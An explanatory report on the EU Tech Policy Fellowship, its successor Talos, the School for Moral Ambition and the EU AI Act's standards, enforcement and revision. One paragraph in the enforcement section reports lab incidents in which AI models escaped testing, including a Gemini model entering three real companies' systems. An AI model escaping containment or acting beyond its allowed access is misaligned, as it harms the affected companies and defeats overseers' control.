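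There is less sign that the United States will copy the Act. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, acknowledged that Washington opposed international regulation because it feared it would harm innovation, and that President Trump had dismissed existential risk from AI as a "hoax". The EU has also postponed some of its own rules. So far, the case for the Brussels Effect in AI rests mostly on how companies behave, and it would be much stronger with examples of a developer changing a model worldwide because of the Act.

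### The four routes to influence

In November 2022 Training for Good named four main ways it expected fellows to have an impact: technical standards, international cooperation, enforcement, and the last stage of the Act's negotiations or a later revision. The Act was still a draft then. It now bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets strict rules for "high-risk" uses such as sorting CVs, as the European Commission's *AI Act* explains. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including those behind chatbots.

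#### Technical standards

Standards turn the Act's legal requirements into detailed instructions. If a company follows a standard that the EU has formally recognised, authorities must presume that it complies with the rules the standard covers. TFG expected writing the standards to take until spring 2025, close to the official deadline of April 2025, which the standards bodies missed. The Council of the EU gives the revised deadline as August 2026, while the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council's date is more plausible, because the Commission revised its request for the standards only in June 2025.

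Most of the work was unfinished by either date. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas in which the Commission asked for standards, from risk management to human oversight. The standards bodies adopted the first standard, on quality management, in July 2026, and it gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. The others were still in development that month.

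The delay has kept this route open for longer than TFG expected, but newcomers may find it hard to use. Experts join through their national standards bodies. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC, the two European bodies in charge, decided to speed up the work. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a small group of "already-active experts" who would finish six of the most delayed drafts. A fellow who joined the work in 2023 might have been in that group, but 2026 would probably have been too late to join.

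A bigger problem for people mainly worried about advanced AI is that the standards under development concern high-risk uses. By October 2026 the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models. It relies on the Code of Practice for those models, although following the code does not bring the same legal presumption. Work on standards could still prevent a lot of harm, but it has little to do with the catastrophic risks that TFG gave as a reason for the fellowship.

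#### International cooperation

TFG's examples were export controls and "compute governance", which means influencing AI through the supply of computer chips. The summer 2024 round covered the broader theme through a specialisation in international governance. The EU's aims in autumn 2026 differed from TFG's examples. According to Uuk, Virkkunen promised to keep pursuing an international agreement on AI security, and the EU backed a proposal by Finland and Norway, signed by 20 other countries, for a body to monitor AI safety. Talks were also under way in the G7.

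Even a monitoring body with no power to restrict anyone would help governments learn about incidents sooner. But most of the leading developers are in the United States, so an agreement without the United States would leave them out. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in late November that Brussels was looking at a global deal after the American midterm elections. For now this is the least certain of the four routes, and a junior person in Brussels can do little about the main obstacle.

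#### Enforcement

TFG called enforcement a prerequisite for the Brussels Effect, and this route looks best in late 2026. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to require developers of general-purpose models to provide information, give it access to a model for testing, and reduce risks. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover or have a model withdrawn from the market. It intends to start with discussions and use these powers where discussions are not enough.

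The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, had found the Office very cooperative until then. Developers of models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable systems, had to answer extra questions. The Office also opened a whistleblower channel and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing.

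After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic reported similar incidents, and Google said in September that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a security test. In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, Soares (2026) found that legal experts were questioning how far the EU's powers reached. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and Euronews asked in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) whether the AI Act covers models that escape from testing. The answer may depend on whether rules for products on the market also apply to what a company does with a model before release.

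The Commission needs people who understand both the law and the technology to answer questions like this. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit's staff at 36. One capable recruit can make a noticeable difference in a team that small, which is the best argument for a programme like TFG's. It is also a reason to choose help with Commission applications over a placement, at least for anyone with a realistic chance of being hired.

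Enforcement outside Brussels is further behind. National authorities will handle much of the work on high-risk systems, but according to one report citing a European Parliament briefing, only eight member states had told the Commission about their single contact points by March 2026, seven months after the deadline. TFG focused its help with applications mainly on the Commission and party politics, so it may have paid too little attention to jobs in national regulators.

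#### Revising the Act

TFG expected fellows to influence the end of the negotiations on the Act and build career capital for a later revision. The 2023 placements were well timed to influence the negotiations, since they were due to run from September 2023 to February 2024, shortly before the EU adopted the Act.

The revision came before many fellows could have become senior enough to shape it. The Council gave the Commission's "Digital Omnibus on AI" final approval on 29 June 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and it took effect on 27 July. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law postpones the duties for high-risk systems, reduces paperwork for smaller companies, and bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

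TFG was right to expect a revision, but this one did more to delay the Act's main safeguards than to strengthen them. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act regulates too much and imposes too much on high-risk systems, also criticised the revision, calling the changes "more cosmetic than real" in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*. Most of the high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. Anyone who wants to shape the next revision may therefore have to argue about rules that companies have barely begun to follow.

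## Results, successor organisations and van Putten's return to AI policy

Almost every figure for the fellowship's results comes from Training for Good (TFG) or Talos, the organisation that took over the fellowship. The early figures count placements TFG arranged. The later ones count former fellows who found relevant jobs, which is closer to what the founders wanted.

### From 12 fellows to 130

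The first edition had 12 fellows. In its November 2022 update, Training for Good (TFG) reported that six were at think tanks, four had received help applying for jobs at the European Commission and elsewhere, and two were pursuing other goals. The same update put the number of placements at seven. One fellow may have finished or left early, but TFG did not explain the difference. Fellows rated their likelihood of recommending the programme at an average of 4.9 out of 5. They were asked after the study group and the week in Brussels, so the score does not cover the placements.

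By the summer of 2023 the number of placements had risen to 13, according to a job advertisement by Training for Good (TFG). The second edition's placements were not due to start until September, so about half of the 13 had probably not begun. Several former fellows worked at think tanks. One had co-founded a think tank that worked with the United Nations, and had written an article for *The Economist* with the AI researcher Gary Marcus. These are impressive jobs for people early in their careers, but TFG had chosen its best examples. It also warned against drawing strong conclusions so soon, because a career change can take 18 months or more.

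In December 2023 Training for Good reported a total of about 30 fellows and said that "a significant number" had moved into European AI governance. Two years later Talos Network gave the first percentage, reporting in a fundraising appeal that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025, or 70 per cent, had moved into roles "directly contributing to advanced AI policy and safety". In 2026 it reported a total of 130 alumni and a rate of over 70 per cent.

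Seventy per cent is a high rate for a field that is hard to enter, but Talos did not explain how it counted. A permanent post at the EU AI Office and a short contract at a think tank might both qualify, and the 58 might include people who left a relevant job after a year. Talos also mentioned in the appeal an alumni network of more than 100 people, but did not explain why the percentage covered only 83. The others may have finished too recently to count. If they were all fellows and none had found a relevant job, the rate would be below 58 per cent.

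Talos's own target was more modest. Conrad, who worked for Talos, set goals for 2030 in *Talos Network needs your support in 2025*, an appeal on the crowdfunding site Manifund. The goals were more than 400 graduates and more than 200 people moved into AI policy careers, about half the number of graduates. Conrad may have been cautious, or may have expected later graduates to have more trouble finding jobs as their number grew.

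### The external evaluation

The external review that the founders had promised in 2022 could have settled some of these questions. Charity Entrepreneurship's profile of TFG later gave the date as October 2023 and described the purpose as estimating the fellowship's counterfactual impact, meaning how fellows' careers differed from what they would have been without it. The founders had first promised to publish the review by default, but by then they were promising to share it with donors and publish as much as possible. In December 2023 TFG wrote that the evaluation was under way and that it expected to publish the results in early 2024.

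Neither TFG nor Talos seems to have published them. TFG was splitting up at the time, so the work may have stalled, or donors may have received a private version. The founders had said in 2022 that the evaluation was meant to inform decisions about growth, but it came too late to inform the biggest one. TFG had already decided to double the fellowship's size, citing "initial indicators" that it was highly effective.

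When Talos appealed for money in late 2025, its independent evidence was an 80,000 Hours survey of AI safety organisations about their hiring needs. According to Talos, it ranked second in the world in that survey as a source of AI policy talent. The ranking is useful because employers know whom they want to hire, but it does not show whether the same people would have found the same jobs without Talos.

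Hosts' willingness to take more fellows is weaker evidence. In *Welcoming the October 2025 intake of Talos Fellows*, the Centre for Future Generations announced three new fellows and described an ongoing relationship with Talos, which paid for the placements. A think tank has good reason to accept a capable person for several months at someone else's expense. The number of hosts that then hired their fellows with their own money would be stronger evidence.

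### Would someone else have done the job?

TFG's plan for estimating its own impact comes down to one formula:

*impact = (expected lifetime impact − counterfactual lifetime impact) × share owed to TFG*

Suppose a fellow will do 100 units of good after the fellowship and would have done 60 without it. The difference is 40 units. If TFG takes half the credit, because the host and the funder also helped, its impact is 20 units. Dividing the credit stops several organisations from each claiming all 40.

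Even with reliable numbers, the formula would leave out the other applicants for the job. A reader of Talos's 2025 appeal wrote that their biggest question was whether fellows "do more to reduce AI x-risk than the counterfactual hire", meaning the person the employer would otherwise have chosen. X-risk, or existential risk, is a threat to humanity's survival. Suppose the runner-up would have done 90 units of good in the same job, and either person would do 60 in another career. Hiring the fellow then adds 10 units, but the formula gives 40.

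This objection is serious, especially for permanent jobs that attract many good applicants. It is weaker for the placements, because Talos pays for them and a host can take a fellow without turning anyone else away. It also matters less if employers cannot find qualified people, because the runner-up may then be much worse or may not exist. Talos believes this is the case in Europe. It could test that belief with little effort by asking employers that had hired its fellows who they would have chosen instead, and how much worse that person would have been.

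Talos expected to spend €2.5 million in 2026 and to support about 50 fellows a year. As a rough illustration, that is €50,000 per fellow. If 70 per cent of them move into relevant jobs, that makes 35 career changes at about €71,000 each. The cost per career change that Talos caused depends on how many of the 35 would have happened anyway.

| Share that would have happened anyway | Career changes caused | Cost of each |
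|---|---|---|
| None | 35 | €71,000 |
| A fifth | 28 | €89,000 |
| Half | 17.5 | €143,000 |
| Four-fifths | 7 | €357,000 |

These figures overstate the fellowship's cost, because the budget also pays for Talos's other programmes and its alumni network. One more placement costs a donor much less, about €20,000 for six months by Talos's estimate.

Even €143,000 could be money well spent. *Policy Expert AI in Europe*, a 2026 job advertisement from the School for Moral Ambition, listed a salary of €66,400 to €75,000 a year, so the same sum would pay an experienced specialist for about two years. A fellow is probably the better investment if they stay in AI policy for twenty years, but probably not if they leave after two. Talos has not published figures on how long its alumni stay.

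### The Tarbell Fellowship and the split

TFG's second fellowship, the Tarbell Fellowship, trained early-career journalists. It offered them a stipend of up to $50,000, an experienced mentor, weekly online training and two weeks in Oxford. It received over 950 applications for its first year, 2023, and expected to accept up to ten people. By summer 2023, TFG had placed three fellows at *TIME* and helped another freelance for *The New Yorker*.

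The founders had first intended Tarbell for journalists interested in global poverty, animal welfare and existential risks. Within a year they were advertising it to people who wanted to cover AI. Both of TFG's fellowships were now mainly about AI, but they needed different contacts and hosts, so there was a reasonable case for separating them.

TFG announced in December 2023 that the policy fellowship would move to a new organisation, then called the Talos Institute. It advertised for an executive director, at €70,000 to €90,000 a year, and for someone to run the fellowship. The director would be free to add careers advice, events for policymakers or placements in other fields such as biosecurity. Tarbell became a separate organisation, and Tarbell and Talos each had a 2024 budget of more than $1.5 million, according to Conrad.

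Talos still had no permanent leader when Conrad wrote the appeal for 2025. Crosson was interim executive director but was about to leave to focus on running Tarbell, and Talos was looking for a new chief executive. Conrad's list of the team did not include van Putten.

Van Putten probably left TFG, or at least stopped running it day to day, between autumn 2023 and spring 2024, but the exact date is unclear. Charity Entrepreneurship's profile still listed him as a director of TFG in 2023, after applications for the 2024 fellowship had opened. By March 2024 he was a co-founder of the School for Moral Ambition, after months of preparing its launch.

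Only about 30 people had joined the fellowship by December 2023. Most of the 83 alumni on whom Talos based its 70 per cent figure therefore took part later, as did more than three-quarters of the 130 it reported in 2026. Van Putten deserves credit for helping to start the programme and for its first two editions, but the 70 per cent is mainly a result of the organisation that Crosson and others ran after him.

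### Talos, its funders and its senior recruits

The fellowship has depended heavily on one American funder, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to TFG, totalling $461,069, for two cohorts and general running costs. Talos wrote in late 2025 that most of its budget had historically come from this funder. Conrad's appeal on Manifund raised nothing, but Talos found enough money elsewhere to continue.

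Talos described this dependence as probably the biggest obstacle to new kinds of placement. Some government bodies cannot accept, or do not want, a temporary colleague paid entirely by a single foreign donor. Their caution is reasonable, since a fellow in a ministry may see confidential drafts and help write rules that the donor cares about. Talos wanted €200,000 from other donors for placements in European government institutions, enough for ten junior placements. This is only 8 per cent of the planned budget, so Talos would still rely mainly on its existing funders.

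The Future of Life Institute's *Talos Network* (2026) lists a newer grant of $129,000 for the fellowship. This adds a donor, but the institute is also American. It campaigns on AI policy itself and is among the organisations that Talos names as hosts for its fellows.

Talos has also begun to recruit older people. Its Policy Leaders Programme, launched in 2026, is for professionals with at least ten years' experience who could move straight into senior positions or start new organisations. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *AI Policy Leaders Programme* lists a summit in Brussels, coaching, pay of €5,000 a month and an online course that participants can combine with a job, and gives a deadline of 6 December 2026. Talos budgeted €50,000 for a year-long senior placement.

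The founders of TFG had argued that help makes the biggest difference at the start of a career. Talos now thinks a shortage of senior people may be one of the main constraints in European AI policy, though it acknowledged before the launch that this was untested. Both could be true, because a graduate has more working years ahead, while a former head of department can manage a team soon, and the EU is already using its enforcement powers. Talos called the first pilot strong and is expanding the programme. It also plans to start an incubator in February 2027 for people who want to found AI policy organisations, much as Charity Entrepreneurship helped to create TFG.

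### The School for Moral Ambition

Van Putten's workshops at EA Netherlands had earlier led him to the idea of recruiting experienced people, and the School for Moral Ambition gave him a chance to try it on a larger scale. Bregman met him in June 2023, while writing a book about people who devote ambitious careers to solving large problems. In his launch essay for the School, Bregman wrote that several years before ChatGPT, van Putten had lured experts away from big technology companies to work on EU policy. Bregman wanted to do the same with talent from the oil, tobacco and finance industries.

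Bregman's account of the fellowship is flattering. TFG announced the programme in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared, and expected many fellows to be recent graduates. Some may have come from technology companies, but the programme was not designed to recruit from them. TFG's record was in placing people early in their careers, so the School was trying something less proven than Bregman suggests.

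Van Putten directed the School for Moral Ambition's first fellowships. The School's *Meet the Inaugural Cohort of the Moral Ambition Fellowships* reports that his team chose 22 people from 653 applicants after four rounds of selection over two months. The School mainly sought people with around ten years of work experience, though it accepted applicants with three. The fellows worked on reducing smoking and moving Europe towards more plant-based food, and a fellowship on fair taxation followed.

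The format resembles that of the EU Tech Policy Fellowship. Fellows train for a month and then spend six months at a campaign group or think tank. They receive an income throughout, but The School for Moral Ambition's *Fellowships* states that they have no guarantee of a job afterwards. That is a larger risk for someone with a mortgage and children than for a graduate. The School offers a few part-time places to people who want to keep their jobs, but does not fund these places.

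In April 2026, van Putten set out the reasoning behind fellowships in *Europe’s biggest policy fights need more than politicians*. Industries that oppose reform of farming, tobacco and tax rules can afford large lobbying operations, while the organisations on the other side lack lawyers, economists and communications specialists. He argued that the problem was "a lack of people" and that good ideas and political will already existed. A fellowship helps professionals move into these organisations by giving them pay, training and new colleagues.

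The article's own evidence points at least as much to a lack of money. Van Putten described the campaign groups as underfunded and wrote that private firms could pay several times their salaries. If so, many people might make the move for a decent wage, and they would still need someone to pay them after a seven-month fellowship ended. His best answer is that most of the first European cohort stayed in the field and several took permanent jobs with their hosts. However, he gave no exact numbers, and people willing to leave a good job for such a programme may have changed careers anyway.

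The School for Moral Ambition's count of its fellows also varies. One version of its page *A movement of ambitious idealists* gives 38 people placed since 2024, and another gives 92. One version may be out of date.

### AI in Europe

In April 2026 van Putten promoted three European fellowships, none of them on AI. By late summer The School for Moral Ambition was calling AI its "newest cause", and van Putten was leading the programme and hiring two people to join him. One was a policy expert, who needed at least six years' experience and existing contacts among officials and journalists. The other post, described in the School's *Program Assistant AI in Europe*, was for someone with two to four years' experience.

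The new programme is closer to advocacy than to TFG's work. The School wants talented people to work on AI, but most of the listed tasks involve introducing experts to decision-makers, briefing officials, writing articles and organising roundtables and private dinners. It has not announced an AI fellowship, which may be sensible because Talos already trains junior and senior people for the same field and has a four-year head start.

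The School argues that Europe has more influence over AI than it uses, for three main reasons. The first is that every advanced AI chip passes through machines built in the Netherlands. In *An Inconvenient Truth About AI*, Bregman names the company that builds them, ASML, and explains that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC cannot make the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic need without it. The other two reasons are the reach of European rules and the fact that other middle-sized powers do not want to leave AI to a few companies and the governments closest to them.

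ASML's position is the most distinctive of these advantages and the hardest to use. Refusing to sell machines would hurt a European company and its customers without removing the machines already in Taiwanese factories, so governments could credibly threaten it only in an extreme case. ASML's position might be more useful to them as a reason for others to include them in negotiations, for example on safety testing or chip security. The argument about rules depends on how strong the Brussels Effect is in AI. The Finnish and Norwegian proposal for a monitoring body gives some recent support to the argument about alliances.

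TFG wrote about threats to humanity's survival, while the School's advertisements emphasise AI-enabled attacks on public infrastructure and economic dependence so deep that others could use it against Europe. More officials will recognise the School's concerns, which should make it easier to get meetings. But the two sets of concerns can lead to different policies. Bregman wants Europe to build data centres quickly because the United States has 74 per cent of the world's computing power and Europe less than 7 per cent. That would reduce dependence, but it could also add a competitor to a race that many people worried about catastrophic risk want to slow down. Van Putten has not said publicly how he would choose between reducing dependence and slowing the race, though the School counts data centre capacity among Europe's sources of influence.

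The assistant's tasks include keeping a list of the claims the strategy depends on, following the evidence for each, and proposing a change when one looks wrong. TFG had similar intentions in 2021, when it promised control groups. A list is easier to maintain than a control group, and it would be more useful if the School published it, so that people outside the team of three could point out mistakes. Applications for both posts closed in September 2026, and the School hoped the new staff would start by 1 November. It does not seem to have announced any results from the programme since then.
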